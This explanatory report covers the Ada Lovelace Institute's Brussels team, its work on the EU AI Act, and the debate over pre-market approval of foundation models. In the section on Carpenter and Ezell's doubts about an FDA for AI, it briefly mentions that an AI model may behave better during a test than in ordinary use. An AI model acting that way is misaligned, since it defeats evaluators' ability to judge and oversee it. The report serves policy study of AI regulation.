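# The Ada Lovelace Institute's Brussels policy team and the EU AI Act

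## Who are the Ada Lovelace Institute's Brussels staff, and how do they work?

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a research institute in London that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. It has a small office in Brussels, whose staff study EU technology law and try to influence it. Since 2021 their main subject has been the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The institute began this work with one policy lead, and in 2024 it advertised for a researcher to work under that lead.

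The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. According to the institute, eight other bodies helped found it, including the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. The foundation has funded the institute from the start, and its HR department handles questions from applicants for the Brussels jobs.

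### The AI Act and how the EU made it

Three institutions make most EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each decide what changes they want. The three negotiate a single text in trilogues, closed meetings between a few representatives of each. By that stage the negotiators mostly choose among existing versions, so an outside group with a new idea does better to raise it earlier, while the Parliament and the Council are still drafting.

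Trilogues are long and sometimes fail. techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2026) describes a session on 28 April 2026 about the AI omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act. The negotiators talked for about 12 hours without reaching agreement, mainly because of a dispute over industrial products that contain AI and are already covered by other EU laws. They reached a deal later, and the omnibus became law in July.

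The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Parliament and the Council reached political agreement on it in December 2023, and it came into force in August 2024.

Its basic idea is to regulate uses of AI according to the harm they could do. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring and the indiscriminate scraping of photographs to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The omnibus added the ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from December 2026.
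- **High risk.** This level includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers. It brings the Act's main duties, on data, documentation and human oversight, which the omnibus postponed.
- **Limited risk.** Here the duties are mostly about openness: people should know, for example, that they are talking to a chatbot.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Most AI systems belong here, and the Act asks little or nothing of the companies behind them.

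Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Fewer fall on the deployer, such as an employer who uses the system to rank applicants. The institute calls someone in the applicant's position an "affected person". A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build products on. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers of those models.

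### The policy leads

In July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the institute advertised for someone to influence the proposal. The job description *European Public Policy Lead* (2021) offered an 18-month contract and set aside half of the working time for advocacy and for building relationships with lawmakers, officials and other organisations. Alexandru Circiumaru, who had trained in law, held the post in 2022. According to the institute, Circiumaru had worked for human rights and digital rights groups and for the European government affairs team of a large technology company, coordinating that company's work on AI.

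Circiumaru's main publication on the Act was *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI*, a set of 18 recommendations. *Artificial intelligence* (2022), in EU Reporter, carried the institute's announcement of its proposed amendments on 1 April 2022, while the Parliament and the Council were still working on their own versions. By June the institute was advertising the job again in a second listing, *European Public Policy Lead* (2022), so Circiumaru was lead for about a year at most, give or take a notice period. Circiumaru's next job was at the Commission, as a case handler in the competition department.

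Connor Dunlop took over the post sometime after June 2022 and held it during the 2023 trilogues, for which the team wrote a briefing that October. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's staff profile, Dunlop had previously worked in EU public affairs (representing organisations before the EU institutions), leading a team's work on the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on compensation for harm. The OECD's profile, *Connor Dunlop*, also lists work at the UN Refugee Agency and The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank.

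The OECD profile of Dunlop also gives a later title, EU and Global Governance Lead, and a wider brief that includes policy outside Europe. It is unclear when the title changed. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, used the earlier title in its own profile, *Connor Dunlop*, which lists Dunlop as a speaker at a 2025 conference on AI governance.

In August 2025 the institute advertised the lead's job again, as *Head of EU and Global AI Governance* (2025), with a salary from €75,000 and a closing date of 8 September. Some undated profiles still list Dunlop as the lead. The job had changed in four years, as the institute's three descriptions of it show.

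| Date | Title | Contract | Division of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | European Public Policy Lead | 18 months | 50% engagement and advocacy, 20% expertise on the draft law, 15% communications, 10% strategy, 5% management |
| June 2022 | European Public Policy Lead | 2 years | 50% engagement and advocacy, 20% adapting the institute's research for European audiences, 15% policy research, 10% strategy, 5% management |
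| August 2025 | Head of EU and Global AI Governance | 2 years | 40% strategy, engagement and communications, 40% policy research, 20% management |

The categories do not match exactly, because in 2025 the institute counted strategy and communications as part of engagement. Together, the three made up 75% of the job in 2021 and 40% in 2025. The share probably fell because the Act had passed, which left less need to argue for amendments and more need for research on how to interpret and enforce the law.

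The full job description, also titled *Head of EU and Global AI Governance* (2025), made the head responsible for one researcher, occasional secondees and outside consultants. The institute had advertised the researcher's post in spring 2024 in *Researcher (EU Public Policy)* (2024), with a starting salary of €42,000 and a preference for Brussels over London. The duties in the accompanying job description (2024) ranged from interviews and literature reviews to daily monitoring of policy news. Projects then under way covered how to assess systemic risks, the division of responsibility along the AI supply chain, liability, and comparisons between countries.

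None of these contracts ran for more than two years. The Act took forty months from proposal to entry into force, so a lead who stayed for one contract could not follow it from start to finish, and continuity had to come from London.

### Colleagues in London

The Brussels lead reports to Michael Birtwistle, an associate director whose post now covers law and policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute says this remit covers the UK and the EU in particular. Birtwistle previously led work on regulation at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body. The institute's director is Gaia Marcus, a former civil servant with a background in government data strategy, according to London Tech Week's *Gaia Marcus*. Birtwistle and Marcus both speak for the institute on EU law, so a statement from either gives the institute's position but may not be the Brussels lead's work.

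Julia Smakman and Valentina Pavel, two senior researchers in the law and policy team, took on public roles when the Commission proposed to loosen its digital laws in late 2025. Smakman was one of two speakers at a February 2026 briefing for grant-makers, announced in the European AI & Society Fund's *Webinar*. Jahangir interviewed her for the news site Tech Policy Press in *What is Europe trying to achieve with its omnibus and sovereignty push*. Pavel moderated a panel on the subject, *Unpacking the real world impact of the Digital & AI Omnibus*, at CPDP, a data protection conference in Brussels.

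### Who pays for the EU work

The European AI & Society Fund, formerly the European AI Fund, makes grants to organisations that work on AI in the public interest. Its first grant to the institute, €45,000 in 2021, paid for research on Covid vaccine certificates, which was unrelated to the AI Act. The fund then awarded the institute €88,000 for the two years from November 2022 (European AI Fund, 2023). The institute undertook to use this money to inform the debates on the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive, help write technical standards, and develop methods for auditing AI systems. The award was the fourth smallest of the 14 in that round.

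Two more grants followed. The first, of €59,032, ran to December 2025. The Fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* (2024) describes the institute's plans for it: more work on liability, a study of how the public might benefit from AI, and research on how the new AI Office should operate. The Fund's *Grantee Database* lists the current grant as €80,000 for two years from January 2026. It covers the Act's implementation, dealings with the AI Office, and the omnibus.

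The institute has called this support "core" to its EU work, in a testimonial for the Fund's announcement, *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*. But the three grants since 2022 average about €44,000 a year, while starting salaries for the two Brussels posts total €117,000 a year before tax, not counting travel, rent or commissioned research. Most of the money must come from elsewhere, presumably the Nuffield Foundation.

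### How the team tries to influence the law

In its 2025 vacancy notice, the institute said it picks few policy subjects and takes them up early, based on lengthy research, legal analysis or public deliberation. It also said it builds relationships with decision-makers and partner organisations, draws on social science and public views as well as technical expertise, and gives officials briefings and tools for assessing unfamiliar technology.

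The institute's page *Ada in Europe* shows what this has meant in practice. The institute publishes explainers on the Act and on foundation models, its usual term for GPAI models, for readers who need the basics, and policy briefings for people working on the text. It commissioned outside experts to analyse liability, a specialised field of law. It also holds its own meetings, such as a roundtable in May 2023 on how civil society groups could take part in writing AI standards. Standards matter because a company that follows the EU's official ones is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, so the people who write them decide much of what the law requires.

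The claim to act early has some support. The institute dates its first call for regulating foundation models to early 2022, well before ChatGPT made such models famous that November. The institute also makes the larger claim that it helped the EU institutions conceive a stronger AI Office in place of the AI Board in the original proposal. The page gives no names, dates or documents to support this, so it remains the institute's own account.

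The team also works with other organisations, but not in the way a campaign group does. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, coordinates joint campaigns on the Act and tries to mobilise the public. The institute wants its Brussels lead to build coalitions too, but the 2021 job description includes government agencies and industry among the possible partners and requires a "non-partisan voice". In an *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*, which the European AI & Society Fund published soon after the political agreement, Dunlop credited the fund's other grantees with teaching the team about advocacy and details of the legislation, and above all with keeping its attention on people when the technology was moving fast. He also described the period around the final trilogue as "all consuming", and said the wider research had to wait. An office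 of that size has limited time to both follow a negotiation and do research.

It is harder to establish how often the team met officials. Transparency International EU explains in *New data, more corporate access* that until December 2024 the Commission's disclosure rule covered only commissioners, members of their private offices and directors-general, who head its departments. The Commission then extended the rule to all its managers, adding about 1,100 people. Officials below the rank of director-general do much of the detailed work on a law, so a conversation with a Commission specialist during the 2023 trilogues may have left no public record.

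Other sources show a few contacts with Commission officials. Paul Nemitz, a principal adviser on justice policy at the Commission, and the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle co-chaired the expert group behind the institute's report *Rethinking data and rebalancing digital power*. Karolina Mojzesowicz, deputy head of a data protection unit at the Commission, spoke on the CPDP panel that Pavel moderated. So the institute can get Commission officials to work or appear with it, but the report was about data policy in general, and the panel took place after the Act had become law.

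## What did the team ask for to protect people affected by AI, and what became law?

On 31 March 2022 the institute published two papers on the Commission's proposal. One was an expert opinion it had commissioned from Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law. The other was the set of 18 recommendations that Circiumaru worked on, and it turned many of Edwards's criticisms into amendments.

Edwards (2022), in *Expert opinion*, traced the proposal's main weaknesses to its model, EU product safety law. That law puts most duties on the manufacturer, who makes sure that a product such as a toy or a dishwasher is safe before selling it. But an AI system can change after sale, with new data and new uses, and several organisations may have built it together. In Edwards's example, an academic puts an algorithm online, a start-up uses it to train a model, a cloud company builds the model into a service,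 and a government department buys the service to deal with the public. The system may become high-risk only when the department starts using it, but the department may have no access to the model or its training data, and the earlier suppliers can say they never intended a high-risk use.

Edwards's other main complaint was that the proposal gave people no rights when someone used AI on them. The "user" in the Commission's text was the organisation running the system. A student graded by software could not complain to a regulator under the proposal, and nobody had to consult students beforehand. Edwards contrasted this with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, where complaints from individuals and activists have been crucial to enforcement. She suggested an EU ombudsman for AI who could group similar complaints and pass them on.

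The Ada Lovelace Institute's *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* (2022) prioritised two changes to the Act. The first was to write "affected persons" into the text, including people whose personal data an AI system does not process. The second was to let those people complain to market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that police products on sale), go to court and bring collective actions.

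Lawmakers did not fully adopt three of the other recommendations. The institute wanted to classify systems by their reasonably foreseeable purpose, but the Act uses the purpose that the provider intends. The institute also wanted deployers to evaluate the effects of high-risk systems at regular intervals, which the Act does not require in that form. Finally, it wanted a ban on emotion recognition, with narrow exceptions. The Act bans it only at work and in education, and allows it in those settings for medical or safety reasons.

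### The October 2023 briefing

By autumn 2023, the trilogues were under way and the negotiators had three versions of the law to work from. The team advised them in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), which lists Dunlop as the contact. The paper covers five areas: a central EU regulator, foundation models, inspection of AI throughout its life, the high-risk rules, and the protection and representation of affected persons.

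On the high-risk rules, the institute mainly opposed a filter that both the Parliament and the Council wanted to add. The Commission's proposal listed eight areas in Annex III, such as education and employment, with specific uses under each, and any system intended for a listed use was high-risk. The filter would exempt a listed system from the duties if it posed no significant risk or played only an accessory part in a decision. Dunlop told Hendrix (2023), in *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations*, that companies could then exclude themselves from the rules.

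The institute also thought the list was too rigid, because the Commission would be able to add new uses within the eight areas but not new areas. It asked for the Commission to be able to add areas too, and for the public to have a way to nominate systems, to which the Commission would have to give a reasoned reply.

On rights, the institute mostly urged the negotiators to keep what the Parliament had already written. This included a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which a deployer works out whose rights a system might harm, and how, before using it. It also included rights to complain, go to court and get an explanation of a decision. The institute supported the Parliament's plans for wider participation in standard-setting because it thought technical standards bodies had neither the expertise nor the legitimacy to settle questions of fundamental rights.

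The citizens' panel was the institute's own proposed addition to the Parliament's text and built on an idea of Edwards's. The panel would be a standing group of members of the public who would advise the AI Office on matters such as changes to the high-risk list or the release of large models. The institute had run something similar in Britain, the Citizens' Biometrics Council.

The table compares these demands with the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

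| Demand | The Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define "affected persons" and call the organisations that use AI "deployers" | Uses both terms but defines only "deployer" | Adopted in part |
| No filter on the high-risk list | Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that meet one of four conditions, unless they profile people | Refused |
| A power to add new areas to the list | Article 7 lets the Commission add uses within the eight areas only | Refused |
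| Impact assessments before deployment | Article 27 requires them of public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Adopted in part |
| Rights to complain and to go to court | Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act adds no right to go to court | Adopted in part |
| A right to an explanation | Article 86 grants one for most high-risk uses on the list | Adopted |
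| Civil society in standard-setting | Article 40 makes the Commission consult stakeholders and calls for balanced representation, without guaranteeing civil society a vote | Adopted in part |
| A citizens' panel | Article 67 creates an advisory forum that includes civil society, but no panel | Refused |

Article 85 lets people complain to an authority but does not entitle them to a ruling on their own case. The authority only has to take complaints into account in its work. The rules on impact assessments also fell well short of what campaigners wanted. In AlgorithmWatch's *Final EU negotiations on AI Act*, civil society groups had called on every public and private deployer of a high-risk system to carry out an assessment and publish it.

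### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a private retailer buys software that reads CVs and ranks the candidates. A recruiter interviews the top ten. One applicant ranks thirtieth and is rejected.

The 2021 proposal classed the software as high-risk because recruitment was on its list of high-risk uses. The provider had to meet the duties for high-risk systems, but could certify its own compliance. The retailer did not have to mention the software to the applicant, who had no right under the Act to complain or ask for reasons. The GDPR offered some help, but its rule on automated decisions mainly covers decisions made without real human involvement.

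If the negotiators had followed the briefing, the retailer would have had to assess the software's effect on applicants' rights before using it. The rejected applicant could have asked for an explanation, complained to the authority and gone to court.

The final Act nearly matches this on information but falls short on the rest. The software is still high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discuss almost the same case, and treat a ranking tool as high-risk even where recruiters can overrule it, because the ranking is a main input to their decision. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses such a system. If the rejected applicant asks, the retailer must explain what part the software played and the main elements of the decision. The applicant can also complain to the authority. But the retailer does not have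 to carry out an impact assessment, because it is a private company that provides no public service.

So the filter makes no difference to this applicant, but it could matter to someone whose CV goes through a tool that only summarises applications. If the provider decides that summarising is preparatory work, the high-risk duties no longer apply to the provider or the employer, and the applicant loses the right to an explanation. The applicant may never learn that the tool exists, and so is unlikely to complain.

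### Is the filter reasonable?

Article 6(3), as published on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts a system from high-risk classification if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or reliability, is always high-risk.

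The argument for a filter is that the areas on the list are broad and much of the software in them does clerical work. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. Another drafts job descriptions from requirements a recruiter has already set. Without a filter, the makers of these tools would have the same duties as the maker of the CV ranker, though applicants would gain very little.

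Some critics consider the rules too demanding even with the filter. Ebers (2024) called for high-risk categories based on evidence and a weighing of risks against benefits, and objected that the Act duplicates existing regulation. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, made a similar complaint about machinery and medical devices. Its *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) reported that manufacturers were already struggling with high-risk classification and overlapping checks. This evidence concerns AI inside products, though, and has little bearing on hiring software.

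To address the problem of clerical software, the institute would have kept every listed use in the high-risk category at first, and let the AI Office or the Commission remove particular uses by guidance once there was evidence that they were harmless. The trouble is that guidance can be slow. Article 6 gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples of what is and is not high-risk, but according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the drafts came out on 19 May. Under the institute's plan, the maker of a harmless sorting tool would have had to comply in full until officials removed that use from the category.

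The briefing is also in some tension with the opinion the institute had paid for. Edwards thought the fixed list arbitrary and wanted reviewable criteria for deciding which systems were high-risk, which is roughly what the four conditions provide. In 2022 the Commission defended its list by saying that providers would not have to assess their own risk and would know whether their systems were high-risk. Eighteen months later the institute was defending the same list. But Edwards had also warned that companies could game a self-assessment, and wanted a third party to certify the result, which the Act does not require.

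A provider that relies on the filter must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the documents, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The exemptions are also narrow under the draft guidelines. For example, software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" for a decision does not qualify as procedural. However, the guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

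On balance, the institute's fear was justified in principle, but the exception for profiling removes most of the danger for job applicants, since it is hard to rank people by their CVs without evaluating them. The remaining risk comes from tools whose makers claim they only describe applicants. Whether anyone notices that such a tool has been wrongly classified will depend on how often the authorities check. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who has studied Article 6 and labour rights, makes a broader criticism, similar to Edwards's, that a law modelled on product safety does too little about employers' power over workers, and that workplaces need their own rules.

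### Why the institute backed the final text

After the political agreement, the governments and the Parliament still had to approve the text. On 30 January 2024 Birtwistle urged them to do so, calling the Act "a workable, pragmatic compromise", though "not perfect" (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024).

Birtwistle expected the Act's duties for high-risk systems to reduce harm from automated monitoring in workplaces and schools and from automated decisions on social benefits. The bans would set a minimum across the EU, which national governments could exceed. Birtwistle also welcomed the rules on general-purpose models and argued that regulation could help innovation by giving businesses more assurance about the technology they were buying.

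Birtwistle also warned that blocking the Act, or delaying it until 2025 or later, would take the EU "back to square one" and leave the largest AI companies free to speed up without safeguards. This is a good argument for accepting a flawed law if the only alternative is no law. The statement mentioned "legitimate concerns around some aspects of the Act" but did not discuss the filter or the limits on impact assessments and complaints. National ambassadors approved the text on 2 February, and the Parliament did so in March.

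### Liability and delay

To help people get compensation as well as an explanation, the institute looked to the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. Claimants often cannot find out how the system that harmed them works, so under the proposal courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm.

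Work on the directive had stalled while the EU negotiated the Act. In the interview with the European AI & Society Fund, Dunlop said restarting that work in 2024 was "essential". The EU was also revising its Product Liability Directive, which Dunlop considered a good start, but gaps remained over immaterial damage and the burden of proof. Both matter to the rejected applicant, who has suffered no injury and cannot inspect the software.

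In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The new Product Liability Directive covers software, but it compensates for harms such as injury and property damage, not for a lost chance of a job. An applicant who wants damages must rely on other law, such as national rules against discrimination.

The AI omnibus then delayed the high-risk duties themselves. According to the National Law Review, the duties for systems on the Annex III list, including hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The omnibus also delayed the duties for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament approved the omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

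Lawmakers gave their reasons in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise companies and check their systems, which made compliance harder than expected. These practical reasons also apply to the institute's own proposals. Giving civil society a larger part in writing the standards might have made them fairer, but probably would not have finished them sooner.

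The industry group DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to pass the postponement quickly and take longer over a deeper reform. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) agreed that the high-risk rules were excessive and concluded that the delay only gave Brussels more time. Because of the delay, the Act does not yet require employers who rank CVs with AI in 2026 to tell applicants. The omnibus may help applicants by letting deployers, as well as providers, process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

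Smakman and Pavel took part in the public debate on the omnibus for the institute. Birtwistle had warned in 2024 about a delay in passing the Act. The EU passed it on time but later postponed the duties that Birtwistle had cited as a main reason to vote for it.

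## What rules did the team propose for foundation models, and do the arguments hold?

In its October 2023 briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued for regulating foundation models themselves as well as the products that companies build on them. One reason it gave was that products can inherit a model's flaws. For example, a company that sells a CV-ranking tool may have adapted a foundation model from a larger developer. If the model undervalues certain applicants, the tool probably will too, and so may other products that rely on the same model.

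Dunlop had been writing about the subject since early that year. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023), in *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, looked at who can prevent harm as a model passes from its developer to the companies and people who use it. They thought the answer depended largely on how the developer releases the model. The institute published the post, but the views were the authors' own.

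A developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its output. The developer can then watch for misuse, cut off a customer or improve the model, but customers may be unable to inspect or retrain it. Or the developer can publish the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. Customers with enough computing power can then examine and change the model, but the developer no longer controls what they do with it.

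The authors saw a difficult trade-off between API access and open release. API access allows more safeguards but leaves control with the most powerful companies. Open release spreads control more widely, but it had already led to racist and sexist output and to copyright lawsuits. They also warned that the two methods overlap in practice. The Bennett School's *The AI Value Chain* (2025), a Cambridge University note that cites their post, gives the same warning.

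The Commission's proposal fitted neither method well. Engler and Renda (2022), like Edwards, had objected that it held a single company responsible for each system. Küspert and colleagues added that under EU product law every product is expected to have an intended purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. They wanted models to meet the same requirements for design, quality and reliability regardless of how developers release them.

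### Why did the team oppose Article 4c?

The Council's version of the Act would have placed some of the high-risk duties on developers of general-purpose AI. But Article 4c would have exempted developers who ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions. The team thought this would let developers disclaim responsibility with a standard legal notice. The burden would then fall on the companies that use the model, which may have neither the money nor the access to fix the model.

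Under the Council's text, the exclusion had to be in good faith and did not count if the developer had good reason to expect misuse. But a developer with thousands of customers could plausibly say it did not know what each of them was doing, so the team's worry was reasonable.

The negotiators dropped Article 4c, and a developer cannot escape the final Act's duties for GPAI models with a disclaimer. Article 25 keeps a weaker version of the idea. A company normally has to help a customer that turns its AI system into a high-risk one, unless the company has clearly said that customers must not do this.

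### The October 2023 proposals

The Parliament had drafted duties for foundation models in its Article 28b. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted negotiators to keep all of them and add several more. A developer would have to tell the AI Office or a national regulator when it began a large training run. It would also have to disclose how much computing power it was using and how the model performed in capability tests. The team wanted to give regulators time to prepare, since they knew much less than developers about upcoming models.

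Before selling the model, the developer would need a third-party conformity assessment. A notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products, would examine the developer's quality management and technical documents. Accredited auditors with full access to the model's API and data would help the notified body. The developer, rather than the regulator, would bear the burden of proof on the model's safety.

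The briefing said that independent audits are consistently better than self-assessments or audits by a firm the developer has hired. But one of the two studies it cited for this reviews research on financial auditing, where auditors can check accounts against settled rules, and no such rules existed for foundation models in 2023.

The developer would then release the model in stages. It would first offer structured access, which limits how people can use, modify and copy the model. Serious problems at this stage would postpone or block a full release. The developer could publish the parameters later, once the regulator was confident the risks were under control. The team contrasted this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users while still in beta testing.

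Compulsory structured access would rule out open release, at least at first, which is hard to reconcile with the February post's call for rules that did not depend on the method of release. The best argument for requiring structured access is that a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

Vetted outside researchers would also get access. They could look for flaws by red-teaming, or attacking a model to make it misbehave. Such tests can break a developer's terms of service, so the team asked for a safe harbour that would legally protect people who audit models in good faith. The team cited the Volkswagen scandal as a reason not to rely on a single check before sale. Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed official emissions tests because their software could detect when they were being tested.

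Developers offering models through an API would have to let users report serious risks, then fix the problem or, if they could not, tell the regulator. People who used a product, or had it used on them, could find out which model it ran on.

The team opposed any blanket exemption for open-source models. It argued that, unlike much traditional open-source software, large open models usually come from companies that expect to profit from them, for example by selling related services. An exemption could also push the cost of compliance onto small firms that adapt the models. Under its proposal, the AI Office could still grant partial exemptions to models built for public benefit.

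### A large open model under the proposals and the Act

Suppose a company plans an open model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. A common estimate of the computing this takes is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to calculate the model's output, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. So training this model takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

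Article 51 of the Act presumes that a GPAI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This model would pass the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through its training. But the company can calculate this before training starts, and the deadline for notifying the Commission runs from when it knows the model will pass the threshold.

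| Stage | The briefing | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Tell a regulator when training starts, and disclose computing power and test results | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold (Article 52) |
| Testing | Pass an independent assessment before sale | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) |
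| Release | Start with structured access and publish the parameters later | No staged release, so the company can publish the parameters at once |
| Information | Give regulators details of the data and tests, and tell users which model a product runs on | Keep technical documents, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Article 53) |
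| Outside research | Give vetted researchers access and legal protection | No general right of access or safe harbour |
| After release | Handle users' complaints about models offered through an API | Report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Article 55) |

Article 54 also requires a company based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

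The largest difference is that the Act does not require independent approval before sale. The company is responsible for testing its own model, although the code of practice adds some external assessment. The Commission can evaluate the model later and restrict or withdraw it, but this would not remove copies people had already downloaded. The briefing's complaints system would also do little once a company had published the model's parameters, because it covers models offered through an API, where the developer can still make corrections.

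A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training data would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the threshold. If the company released this smaller model under a free and open-source licence and published its parameters, Article 53 would require only the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. So the Act exempts smaller open models from some duties, as the team had feared, but not the most capable ones.

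The briefing would have required an independent assessment of both models unless the AI Office made an exception. The team had considered extra duties for the most important models and listed possible measures of importance, such as computing power, spending on training, test results and the number of users. It did not choose between them, but wanted the AI Office to review any threshold every 12 months.

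### The case for approval before sale

Dunlop and Merlin Stein, a researcher at Oxford, argued for approval at greater length in *Safe before sale*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published in December 2023. They interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature to see what AI regulators could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their main comparison was with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category.

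They illustrated the FDA's process with imaginary software that guides a robotic arm to take blood. The developer first agrees a trial plan with the FDA, then tests the software on 50 patients at each of 15 facilities, aiming for 98 per cent accuracy, and submits the results. The developer cannot sell the software until the FDA approves it, and the FDA can ask for more evidence before deciding. After approval, the FDA checks a sample of patient data every six months.

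Stein and Dunlop argued that foundation models are newer than these devices, at least as complex, and potentially as harmful. They proposed requiring similar approval just before general release, because a model's risks can spread quickly from that point. A developer would submit its own test results, those of independent auditors, and perhaps the results of a small trial under controlled conditions. High-risk uses would need further approval.

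The FDA's history supports their case. In 1937 a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States, and a year later Congress required the FDA to review drugs before sale. Stein and Dunlop wanted governments to act on AI before a comparable disaster.

They also acknowledged several weaknesses in the FDA's approach. It focuses on harm to the people who use a product and can miss wider effects on society. A full series of clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies. The FDA also relies on industry for expertise, and about a quarter of its advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period.

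On cost, the team pointed to the European Medicines Agency, which gives small companies advice and lower fees. The success rate of these companies' applications rose from 40 per cent in 2016 to 89 per cent in 2020, though other changes may have contributed.

*Safe before sale* acknowledges the limits of its study. The sample of experts was small, and many of them may already have supported an FDA model. The study also did not try to establish that this model was the best one for AI. The paper therefore gives a useful account of how approval might work, but little evidence that it would work better than other kinds of regulation.

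### Can a regulator approve a foundation model?

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubted that the conditions for FDA-style regulation of AI existed yet. Daniel Carpenter knew the FDA, Stein and Dunlop's model, well, having written a history of the agency that they cite.

One problem is deciding what the regulator has approved. A drug is a particular molecule, and the FDA can combine the results of thousands of patients who took it, but a foundation model can change after approval. Its developer or a customer may fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or connect it to software that gives it new abilities. It is hard to say when these changes make it a different product.

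Stein and Dunlop had a partial answer, also borrowed from the FDA. Developers would list the changes they expected to make, and a substantial change outside the list would lead to new checks. This could work for a developer's own updates, but it would work badly for the open model in the example, because thousands of people could alter it without telling anyone. The approval would then give little information about the versions in use.

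Measuring the risks is harder still. The FDA knows that many drugs can damage the liver and can estimate how often this happens. Carpenter and Ezell argued that for the most advanced AI, experts may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone calculate their probability. Testers mostly look for problems they can imagine. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a bad enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

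Stein and Dunlop proposed starting with a lighter approval process. Developers would disclose information and carry out exploratory tests, and the regulator would set firmer standards as it learned. But a regulator without a standard for what is safe enough has no clear grounds for refusing a model. In its early years, the process would mainly make developers hand over information, which is useful, but a simpler disclosure rule could do the same.

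Carpenter and Ezell said their objections were not an "impossibility result". They also thought that regulators could learn by starting with lighter rules. American drug law began in 1906 without a power to block new drugs, and developed over decades. But they acknowledged that, with a gradual approach, the worst harms might occur before the regulator had learned enough to prevent them.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised a different objection after bringing together experts on the FDA and AI. It concluded that FDA-style checks suit applications better than foundation models. A regulator can test whether a CV-ranking tool treats applicants fairly, but cannot test a general model for everything people might do with it. For foundation models, AI Now suggested looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

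AI Now also described approval before sale as potentially the most powerful point at which to regulate, because companies then have the strongest reason to cooperate. It wanted developers to document their base models so that others could evaluate the applications built on them. Its disagreement with Stein and Dunlop is therefore fairly narrow. Both saw a role for checks on applications and for better documentation from model developers, but Stein and Dunlop also wanted the model itself to require approval.

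AI Now's argument is stronger when the harm depends on how someone uses a model, as in hiring. But a model can also be dangerous in itself, for example if it is able to help with cyberattacks, and a person can misuse that ability without putting an application on the market. Stein and Dunlop have the better argument in those cases.

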